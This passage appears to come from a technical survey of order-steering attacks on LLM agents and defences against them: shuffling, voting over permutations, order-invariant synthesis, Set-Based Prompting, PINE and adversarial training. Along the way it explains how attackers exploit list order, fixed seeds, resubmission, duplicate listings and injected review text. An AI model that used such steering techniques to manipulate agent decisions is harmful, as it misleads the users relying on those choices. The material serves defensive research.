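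Shuffling doesn't make the model less sensitive to order, though, so two customers with identical requests can get different couriers, and neither will know that the result was partly luck. *SCOPE* (2025) found that randomising the order of answer options did not eliminate models' selection bias.

### What shuffling needs in order to work

The shuffle has to come before the top-k cut-off, because otherwise the attacker still decides which items the model reads. If the software shuffles ten products and then takes five, every product has a 50% chance of reaching the model, wherever the attacker put it.

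Random selection works for ten comparable products but not for a million web pages, because five random pages would almost certainly be useless. The system needs to filter for relevance before it shuffles, and an attacker who controls that filter can decide which pages get through.

The software also has to choose the order after the attacker has acted, in a way the attacker can't predict. Suppose a programmer has fixed the random seed, so that the "shuffle" always moves the third item to first place. An attacker who discovers this can put their item third.

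An attacker also shouldn't be able to get a new random order by resubmitting the same evidence after a refusal. If a random order leads to approval 40% of the time, the chance of at least one approval in five attempts is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The system could prevent this by storing its first decision and returning it whenever the same evidence is resubmitted.

Shuffling an honest ranking discards the information it contained. How much this hurts performance depends on the task. Cuconasu and colleagues found no significant loss from putting retrieved passages in random order, but in Dong and colleagues' tests, a single random shuffle of a table's rows and columns hurt performance considerably. A developer could shuffle the items and write each one's original rank beside it, but a label such as "ranked first" would restore a dishonest ranker's influence.

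### Filtering the options, then choosing at random

When several tools can do the same job, the model doesn't need to choose between them. Blankenstein and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3-14B, the user's request and a list of tools, and asked it only which tools could handle the request. Their software then picked one of those tools at random and passed it to the main agent.

They tested the filter on 1,000 requests with eight tools each, of which two to five were suitable. Of the tools it kept, 99.6% were suitable, and it kept 88.6% of all the suitable ones. With GPT-4.1 mini as the main agent, this remedy cut position bias from 0.422 to 0.079. It also cut provider preference, which shuffling alone wouldn't change, from 0.338 to 0.108.

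A model can prefer one tool so strongly that order doesn't matter. In Wang's exploratory test with five tools, DeepSeek-V3, o4-mini and GPT-5.4 mini picked the tool with the most sales language in every trial, wherever it was in the list. Random selection would prevent this if the filter let the other tools through.

An attacker could still take advantage of the filter's mistakes. When only two tools were suitable, it kept 77% of them, and it returned exactly the right pair in 54% of cases. If it drops one of two suitable tools, the other is selected without any random choice. The filter is also a language model reading a list, so which tools it drops could depend on their order. Shuffling the list before the filter reads it would stop an attacker from exploiting this.

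Choosing at random also rewards anyone who lists the same tool several times. A seller with five near-identical entries among ten suitable tools would get half the calls. Many real sellers can add entries, although an adversary who can only change the order can't.

Choosing at random among the acceptable options works well for weather services that all return the same forecast, but much less well for couriers, because it doesn't account for how much better one acceptable courier may be than another.

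### Voting over several orders

Voting still compares the options with each other, but repeats the comparison in different orders. The idea comes from self-consistency, in which a model answers the same question several times and the most common answer wins. In *Found in the Middle*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) adapted it to ranking by shuffling the list before each run, a method they called permutation self-consistency.

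Each run returns a ranking. The method combines them by picking the ranking that differs least from all the others, counting every pair of items that two rankings put in opposite orders. If three runs return ABC, ACB and BAC, the combined ranking is ABC, because it differs from each of the others by only one pair.

Shuffling and voting over 20 runs raised GPT-4's score for sorting arithmetic expressions from 83.5 to 89.6, where 100 is a perfect order. Across the tests, five runs gave on average about two-thirds of the improvement that 20 did. The method could slightly lower scores when the starting order was already good. RankVicuna, a model already fairly resistant to position bias, scored about half a point lower when it reranked passages from a strong search system, though GPT-4 improved on the same passages.

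Newer models can benefit too. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation*, asked models to pick the most factual of four answers to each of 300 questions. Combining scores and rankings from seven orders raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 86.0% to 91.3%, correcting 21 choices but introducing 5 new errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 86.3% to 89.7%, though that gain could be due to chance. Repeating one order seven times gave no reliable improvement, which suggests the benefit came from varying the order rather than just from making more calls.

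These tests had a correct answer and no attacker. Huang and colleagues show why a simple majority vote should help under those conditions. If a random order leads the model to the best answer with probability q, and the K runs are independent, the chance that the best answer fails to win a majority is at most exp(−2K(q − ½)²). This requires q to be above one half, because below that, more votes make the best answer less likely to win a majority.

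For an attacker's option, the same arithmetic depends on the share of orders that favour it. Suppose there are two options and each order always produces the same choice. If 40% of orders favour the target, the chance that it wins at least three of five random orders is:

10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ = 0.230 + 0.077 + 0.010 ≈ 32%

Here is the same calculation for other shares and for a larger vote:

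| Orders that favour the target | One shuffle | Vote over 5 orders | Vote over 25 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 6% | Under 0.1% |
| 40% | 40% | 32% | 15% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | Over 99.9% |

Voting therefore works well against an attacker who depends on a few unusual orders. But if most orders already favour the target, voting makes the target more likely to win than a single shuffle would.

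### Why a vote favoured the attacker's option

Moafi and Vashagh tested a vote on the tree-planting task using all 24 orders. The agent abstained unless an option got at least 16 votes. With this rule, Qwen3 chose the attacker's option in 70% of decisions and abstained in the rest, although it never chose that option in the natural order.

The attacker had no influence over this result, because the vote used every order regardless of when the reports arrived. The result came from how Qwen3 responded to the reports. The natural order happened to be one of those that led away from the target, but it counted for only one of the 24 votes.

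To win 70% of decisions in the vote, the target must have regularly received 16 votes or more. Probably about two-thirds of the orders favoured it when Qwen3 read all four reports at once, as it did in the vote. The figure of about half comes from runs in which Qwen3 read the reports one at a time. If half of the orders had favoured the target in the vote, it would have received about 12 votes and the agent would usually have abstained. Like the barrier, voting was meant to change only the order of the reports, but it also changed how the agent read them.

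So the vote can protect the decision from steering and still produce the result the attacker wanted. This doesn't count as successful steering, because the attacker could have got the same result by doing nothing. But a developer who adds the vote to a working agent should expect some decisions to change, even without an attack.

### Choosing which orders get a vote

Longer lists have too many orders to try every one, so most votes have to use a sample. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) proposes choosing a few orders in which every option appears equally often in every position. Rotating the list is a simple way to do this, and it takes as many rotations as there are items. *Hearing the Order* (2025) found that voting over rotations of the answer options improved the scores of models that answer questions about audio.

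Rotating the items puts each one in every position equally often, but it doesn't balance which item comes before which. This matters in the courier example, where the agent picks Alder if it reads the price report (P) before the reliability report (R), and Birch otherwise. The emissions report (E) makes no difference.

| Starting order | Choices under the three rotations | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| P, R, E | Alder, Birch, Alder | Alder |
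| R, P, E | Birch, Alder, Birch | Birch |

An attacker who controls the starting order can therefore still decide the vote, even though each report appears once in each position. Starting the rotations from a random order would prevent this. The same problem can arise with any fixed set of rearrangements that the software applies to the arrival order.

Voting can also leave much of the disagreement in place. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had five open models grade student answers and flag harmful comments in batches of 25. Putting the same items into new random batches changed 11–22% of the decisions. A majority vote over five orders of each batch left 60–69% of these changes, and a vote over nine orders left 52–60%.

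Part of the reason is that voting over orders can't undo the effect of which other items are in the batch. Similarly, voting after a top-k cut-off can't bring back a document that a dishonest ranker pushed below the cut-off. The rest is mostly statistical, because in Xie and Alanwar's model the number of changed decisions is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders when the effects are small. Averaging the underlying scores over nine orders would therefore leave about a third of the changes, and a majority vote would leave more.

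### The cost in model calls

Warnings, canonical orders and shuffling need no extra model calls, although a barrier has to wait for the slowest tool. Filtering and then sampling adds one call to a small model. A vote over five orders takes five calls instead of one. Huang and colleagues used 21 calls per question for their main results, because they ran the seven-order method three times and averaged the scores. In ChronosAttack, the vote took 24 calls per decision, while the undefended agent, which read the four reports one at a time, took five.

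Calls in a vote can run in parallel, so voting adds expense but little delay. A smaller vote may be enough, since GPT-5.4 got most of its improvement from three orders. Developers can use voting only for consequential choices and a random order for the rest.

For those consequential choices, the extra calls are also useful because a split vote shows that the decision is close or unstable. The agent can then ask a person instead of acting. The other defences can't give this warning, because a single run under a canonical or random order returns one answer and doesn't show whether another order would have changed it.

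## Can a model or an agent pipeline be made independent of order?

Shuffling and voting stop an attacker from choosing the order, but the model still responds to whatever order it reads. Order invariance is a stronger property. It holds when every order of the same items gives the same distribution of outputs:

P(y | order π) = P(y | order π′) for every output y and every pair of orders

Outputs can still vary at random from run to run, but knowing the order wouldn't help anyone predict them.

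An agent's choice can be independent of the order in which tool results arrive, even if its model is sensitive to order. If the software sorts the results before the model reads them, the model always reads the same text, but the choice still depends on the sorting rule. A model that was itself insensitive to the order of the results would make the same choice under any sorting rule, but building one requires changing how its attention works. Extra training can only make an ordinary model less sensitive to order.

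### Summarising each result on its own

The last of the defences in ChronosAttack, order-invariant synthesis, does more than sort the reports. It also stops each report from affecting how the model reads the others. An agent choosing a courier would work like this:

1. A separate model call summarises each report without seeing the other reports.
2. The software arranges the summaries in a fixed order, such as price, reliability, emissions.
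3. A final call reads the summaries and picks a courier.

Arrival order could affect the decision only by changing what one of these calls reads. Each summarising call reads a single report, whose text is the same whenever it arrives. The final call reads the summaries in an order that the software fixed in advance. The distribution of decisions therefore can't depend on arrival order, as long as the agent waits for every report and doesn't pass on arrival times.

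Moafi and Vashagh tested synthesis on the tree-planting task. Under the fixed attack, it reduced the number of trials in which the model chose the attacker's option from 27 of 30 to none for Gemini 3.6 Flash, and from all 30 to none for Qwen3. Against the adaptive attacker, it kept three of the four models at or below their natural target rates. The fourth, GPT-5.6 Terra, had a rate of 3% instead of 0%, a difference of one trial. Synthesis took five or six model calls per decision, about as many as the undefended agent and far fewer than the 24-call vote.

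However, it changed what Gemini chose when nobody was attacking, by 0.30 in total variation. This measure compares two sets of choice probabilities, P and Q:

total variation = ½ Σ |P(c) − Q(c)|

The sum runs over the options c, and the result is the smallest share of choices that must change to turn one distribution into the other. For example, if an agent's choices among three programmes went from 45%, 35% and 20% to 15%, 50% and 35%, the differences would be 30, 15 and 15 points, and the total variation would be 0.30. Two samples of 30 trials from the same distribution would typically differ by 0.10 to 0.15, so chance could explain part of Gemini's shift but probably not all of it.

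The shift seems to have been real, because Gemini chose the target in 37–47% of natural-order trials without a defence and in none of the 30 trials that combined synthesis with the fixed attack. Synthesis therefore protected against this attacker partly by making Gemini choose the target less often than it naturally did. Someone promoting one of the other two programmes would have benefited from the defence without doing anything.

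One possible reason is that a summary leaves things out. A call given only the price report has no information that the couriers are equally reliable, so its summary may omit a small price difference that matters to the choice. The final call also reads the summaries in a fixed order, which may favour one option.

### Searching before everything has arrived

Synthesis makes the agent wait for every result, which is a drawback if it could usefully start its next search sooner. Sorting the early results doesn't make such a search independent of arrival order, because the agent has still read different documents. Confluent Evidence Acquisition (CEA), proposed by Ren and colleagues, lets an agent begin part of its work early under these rules:

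1. Before any documents arrive, a plan splits the question into subquestions and fixes which documents belong to each. For the question about two film directors' death dates, each director would be a subquestion.
2. Work on a subquestion starts only when all its documents have arrived. The model reads them in a fixed order and keeps separate notes for each subquestion.
3. If several subquestions need the same limited search budget, a priority set in advance decides which one gets it.
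4. The search results go only to the subquestion that asked for them. A final call then combines all the answers in a fixed order.

Arrival order can change when the agent starts on each director, but not what it has read by then.

Ren and colleagues prove that the searches, the answers to the subquestions and the final answer have the same joint distribution whatever order the original documents arrive in. The proof assumes that the plan doesn't depend on arrival order, that the search engine always returns the same results for the same query, and that the model's response probabilities depend only on the request it receives. They compare two arrival orders by giving corresponding model calls the same random seed. Each subquestion then starts from the same documents, produces the same notes and makes the same request, so the pipeline chooses the same request for the search and the rest of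 the run is the same.

In the experiments, CEA removed nearly all the sensitivity that early searching had caused. On questions comparing two chains of facts, the excess disagreement between searches fell from 21.5 points to −0.2 with DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 24.4 to −0.7 with GPT-5.6 Luna. Random variation around zero would produce slightly negative values like these.

The fixed priority was essential. In one test, both subquestions usually needed a search, but the agent could make only one. When the search went to whichever request was ready first, the excess disagreement was 21.1 points, even though each subquestion had made its request from complete evidence. With a fixed priority, it was −0.5 points. Accuracy was about 74% either way, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

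Ren and colleagues also let a model write the plans from the questions alone. These are the percentages of correct answers on three collections of multi-step questions:

| Collection | Search after two documents | Wait for all six | CEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2Wiki | 38.5 | 47.9 | 51.1 |
| HotpotQA | 38.9 | 42.0 | 42.5 |
| MuSiQue | 26.8 | 25.8 | 26.8 |

None of the differences between CEA and waiting is statistically significant. Only 38 of the 100 plans for 2Wiki, 5 for HotpotQA and 8 for MuSiQue split the question in two, which gave CEA something to do early. The rest treated the question as a single chain, so CEA waited for every document too.

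Even when a question can be split, CEA saves only a little time. In a timed test on two-part questions with GPT-5.6 Luna, CEA finished its first subquestion 8.7 seconds earlier than the same program did when it waited for all results, but it gave its final answer only 0.8 seconds earlier (26.5 seconds instead of 27.3). A program that waits is easier to build and nearly as fast, so CEA makes most sense when some results are very slow and the question divides cleanly.

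### Why early invariance can waste evidence

A developer might instead want an agent that always searches after reading two documents and chooses the same search no matter which two it read first. Ren and colleagues prove that this requirement can force the agent to ignore what it has read.

Suppose a user asks when a film's director died, and four films share the title. The agent will receive one of four sets of six documents, and each set is about a different film. All four sets include the same two background pages, which don't identify the film. No set includes the director's biography, and one search can find one biography.

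If the two background pages arrive first, the agent can't tell which set it has, so it must make the same choice in all four cases. Invariance then requires that same choice whichever two documents arrive first, even if one of them names the director. The agent therefore runs the same search for all four directors and fails at least three-quarters of the time on average, even though it may already know the name. Without invariance, it could use the name and succeed every time.

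In general, suppose that k sets of documents call for different searches and a single search can satisfy at most b of them. The average failure rate is then at least:

1 − b/k − ρε

Here ε is how much the agent's choice may change, in total variation, between two possible pairs of first arrivals from the same set. The number ρ measures how many such steps separate the informative pairs from a shared one, and it is 1 in the film example. Perfect invariance means ε = 0, which gives a minimum failure rate of 1 − 1/4 = 75%. Allowing a change of 0.1 lowers the minimum only to 65%. Ren and colleagues construct cases in which the failure rate equals the bound, so the bound can't be improved in general.

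The bound applies to agents that must decide after a fixed number of arrivals. CEA avoids it by waiting until the set of documents for a subquestion is complete, however many arrivals that takes.

### Giving every item the same position

A transformer gets information about order from positional encodings and causal masking. To make a model ignore the order of some items, a developer has to remove the information about that order from both, while keeping the order of the words within each item.

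McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, do this with a method called Set-Based Prompting. It numbers the words of every item from the same starting position and stops the items from attending to one another. Here is how it would treat a short prompt with two items, "Alder cheap" and "Birch very reliable", if each word were one token:

| Token | Usual position | New position | Tokens it can attend to |
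|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 1 | 1 | Pick |
| Alder | 2 | 2 | Pick, Alder |
| cheap | 3 | 3 | Pick, Alder, cheap |
| Birch | 4 | 2 | Pick, Birch |
| very | 5 | 3 | Pick, Birch, very |
| reliable | 6 | 4 | Pick, Birch, very, reliable |
| Answer | 7 | 5 | All seven |

If Birch came before Alder in the text, the usual positions would change, but each token would keep its new position and could attend to the same tokens as before. In each layer, attention gives a token a weighted sum of information from the tokens it can attend to, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Every token therefore has the same representation after the first layer as it had before the swap. The same argument applies to each later layer, so the output probabilities also stay the same. The proof works for any transformer and any number of items.

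Set-Based Prompting needs no training, but it makes the final token attend to several tokens that share a position, which never happened in the model's training. The model also can no longer use the first item to interpret the second. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy usually stayed within the range the same model showed under different orders. Llama 3 did less well, and on MMLU exam questions its accuracy with the method was about as low as with its worst order of the answer options. In a test with ten retrieved documents, the method worked best when it removed only part of the order, which gives up the guarantee of order independence.

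Numbering the options raised accuracy but broke the guarantee of order independence, because the numbers put the order into the text. This is a problem for agents, which often cite sources by number. Random labels that stay with their documents when the order changes would avoid it.

*Order Independence With Finetuning* (2025) reports that training a model on prompts in this format significantly improves its accuracy. A training method that widens the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers worked significantly better than the standard one.

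### Letting the items see one another

Some tasks require the model to compare items closely, which is harder if the items can't attend to one another. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, take the opposite approach. Their method, PINE, lets every document attend to every other document in both directions. Since the documents still need positions, it assigns them by relevance:

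1. While processing one document, the model calculates how much attention that document would pay to each of the others if it had no information about position.
2. It averages these scores over the length of each document, so that long documents don't win just by being long.
3. It treats the document it is processing as the last in the list and places the others before it, with the most relevant nearest.

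The positions depend only on what the documents contain, so rearranging the input doesn't change them. PINE recalculates them in every layer, which the proof of invariance requires.

PINE also needs no training. On a test of judging which of two answers is better reasoned, it raised Llama-3-70B's accuracy from 78.9% with shuffled answers to 87.6%, and Qwen 2.5 72B's from 85.5% to 91.3%. On the smaller Llama-3-8B, it scored 73.4%, compared with 56.5% for an older method that, like Set-Based Prompting, processes each item without reference to the others. When the model had to find an answer in retrieved documents, PINE scored 1.2 points higher than ordinary processing with ten documents but 2.0 points lower with 20. With 20 documents it also took about eight times as long, though Wang and colleagues hadn't optimised their code for speed.

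A later test by other researchers was much less favourable. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Order Fairness*, applied PINE to Llama-3.2-3B and found it less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on all five tasks tested. They also asked each question with its context in eight orders and measured consistency as the share of answers that matched the most common one. On questions about Wikipedia passages, the rate was 81.8% for PINE and 89.0% for fine-tuning. A truly invariant model that always gave its most likely answer would score 100%, so PINE's answers must have varied for a reason the proof of invariance doesn't cover, such as random sampling or a flaw in the implementation.

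### Retraining the model to read sets

*Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) combines equal positions with retraining. As in Set-Based Prompting, items in the same set can't attend to one another, but Set-LLM also removes the causal mask from the prompt, so the words within an item can attend to one another in both directions.

Without the causal mask, the barrier between items becomes essential. If all the words in "Alder is great" and "Birch is awful" could attend to one another, "great" and "awful" would share a position and nothing would tie either word to a courier. The model couldn't distinguish this pair from "Alder is awful" and "Birch is great".

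Egressy and Stühmer first trained each model on about 10,000 examples of following instructions, then on the kind of question in the test. These are the percentages of correct answers on a set of common-sense questions with five options, over 24 orders of the options:

| Model | Ordinary, average order | Ordinary, worst order | Vote over the orders | Set-LLM, any order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 77.9 | 68.5 | 78.7 | 80.2 |
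| Gemma 7B | 85.5 | 79.1 | 85.8 | 84.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 74.5 | 64.2 | 75.5 | 76.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.3 | 74.9 | 81.6 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.0 | 77.9 | 84.1 | 85.3 |

The ordinary models had the same training apart from the changes to attention. Across four sets of questions, Set-LLM beat the vote in 16 of 20 comparisons, using one run while the vote used up to 24. These results suggest that a model can be made independent of order without losing accuracy if it can adapt to the change. But every question was multiple choice, and answering those is much easier than the work an agent does with long documents.

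In practice, the guarantee also depends on how precisely the computer does its arithmetic. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, each small number is lost to rounding and the total is 1.00. If it adds the small numbers first, the total is 1.01. Reordering a prompt changes the sequence of such additions, and the rounding errors build up over the layers. Egressy and Stühmer saw no inconsistencies when they ran their models with 32-bit numbers, but they had trained them with faster, less precise 16-bit numbers. Sorting the items before the model reads them should solve the problem with less computation, since the computer would then do the same additions in the same order every time.

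All these methods change how attention works inside the model, which a developer who uses a commercial model through an API can't do. None of the studies tested a commercial model or a whole agent, and the newest models they tested came out in 2024. The methods also work only if it is known which items form a set before the model reads them, so they don't suit an agent that reads one report, writes a note and then reads the next.

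### Training against bad orders

Training can make a model less sensitive to order without changing how it processes text. The simplest approach is to show the model each training question in several orders with the same correct answer, but Chu and colleagues found that this can reduce accuracy. With eight orders of each maths problem in a Chinese collection, Qwen-2.5-3B's consistency rate rose from 78.0% to 83.2%, largely because it repeated the same wrong answers, while its accuracy fell from 28.3% to 18.8%.

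PEARL, by Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), concentrates on the orders that do the most harm. It concerns the worked examples that people put in a prompt to show a model what to do. A second, smaller network looks for an order of the examples that makes the model do badly, and the model then trains on that order. The two networks take turns, which roughly amounts to solving:

min over the model's weights of [max over orders of the model's loss]

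The developer discards the smaller network afterwards, so the trained model costs no more to run.

For each training question, Zhang and colleagues' Stable-RAG runs the model on all 120 orders of five retrieved documents and records the model's internal state just before it answers. It then groups similar states and generates one answer from each group instead of all 120. If some answers are right and others wrong, training teaches the model to prefer the most common right answer to the most common wrong one. If all are wrong and the documents don't contain the answer, training teaches the model to say "I don't know".

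Chu and colleagues use reinforcement learning in a method called Dual Group Advantage Optimization (DGAO). The model answers each question in eight orders and scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training signal has two parts. One compares an answer with the average for the same question, and the other compares that average with the average for the whole batch, to reward questions that the model gets right in most orders:

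signal = α · (question average − batch average) + (1 − α) · (answer's score − question average)

The researchers set α to 0.5, which cancels out the question average and leaves ½ · (answer's score − batch average). Suppose a batch has two questions, one that the model gets right in all eight orders and one that it gets right in four. The batch average is 0.75. A right answer to the stable question gets a signal of ½ · 0.25 + ½ · 0 = 0.125, and a right answer to the unstable one gets ½ · (−0.25) + ½ · 0.5 = 0.125. So at this setting, DGAO gives no extra credit for stability. It rewards right answers across many orders, and a model that gets better at that will usually become more consistent too.

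| Method | Training data | Result on a Llama model | Sensitivity that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL | 1,950 examples from 13 tasks | Worst-order score with four worked examples rose from 30.6 to 39.6 | The average over all orders was 63.1 |
| Stable-RAG | About 15,000 examples | Correct answers to Google users' questions rose from 40.8% to 48.1% | Reordering still often produced wrong answers |
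| DGAO | 2,000 questions per task, in eight orders | On trivia questions with search results, consistency rose from 81.2% to 84.7% and accuracy from 58.7% to 62.5% | 15% of answers differed from the most common one |

PEARL's worst-order score is the most useful of these for judging security, because Chen and colleagues tested the trained model on every order of the examples. Training on randomly shuffled examples raised the worst-order score only to 31.8, so searching for harmful orders during training helped. But an attacker who could choose the order would still have cut the PEARL-trained model's score by more than a third.

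Stable-RAG's results show how an average can hide sensitivity to order. A random shuffle of the documents lowered the trained model's accuracy by less than one point. Zhang and colleagues also kept the document containing the answer in one place and measured how often rearranging the others produced a wrong answer. Training reduced this rate from 50.8% to 28.3% when the answer came first and from 84.4% to 73.0% when it came last.

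None of the three methods guarantees invariance, because training can sample only a few of the possible orders of a long list. A model that resists every order tested may still fail on one that a longer search would find. The researchers measured accuracy and consistency but not steering, so it is unclear how well these models would resist an attacker who wanted them to choose a particular option.

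### What invariance leaves unsolved

Invariance to order would prevent an attacker from gaining anything by rearranging a fixed set of items. It would also make security tests simpler, because testing one order would cover them all. But an agent that always picked the most expensive courier would also be invariant, so invariance is not evidence that a decision is right.

Invariance doesn't make close decisions less fragile either. In the formula for choosing between two options, it sets the advantage of position to zero, so two equally good options each win half the time. A seller who then made one description slightly more persuasive, by the equivalent of one unit of score, would raise that option's chance to 73%. If position no longer decides close calls, wording may, and most attackers find wording easier to control. The developer also could no longer discover that a decision was close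 by running it in different orders.

Ignoring order would be a mistake where it carries meaning, as in an email thread. Set-based methods let the developer mark only some parts of a prompt as unordered, but someone has to decide which parts. An agent could then treat five product pages as a set and still read the customer's emails in sequence.

An invariant model also does not protect against a ranker that controls which items the model reads. In the earlier example of ten ranked items and a cut-off of five, invariance would reduce the attacker's 30,240 possible contexts to 252, one for each selection of five items, but the attacker could still choose the most favourable selection.

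False evidence would work just as well on an order-invariant model, since the fake pages that persuaded Gemini 3 Flash did so wherever they appeared in the results. Invariance might even help someone planting an instruction in a product review. ObliInjection had to test each draft in several random orders because the attacker couldn't know where the review would appear. With an invariant model, the attacker would need to test only one order.
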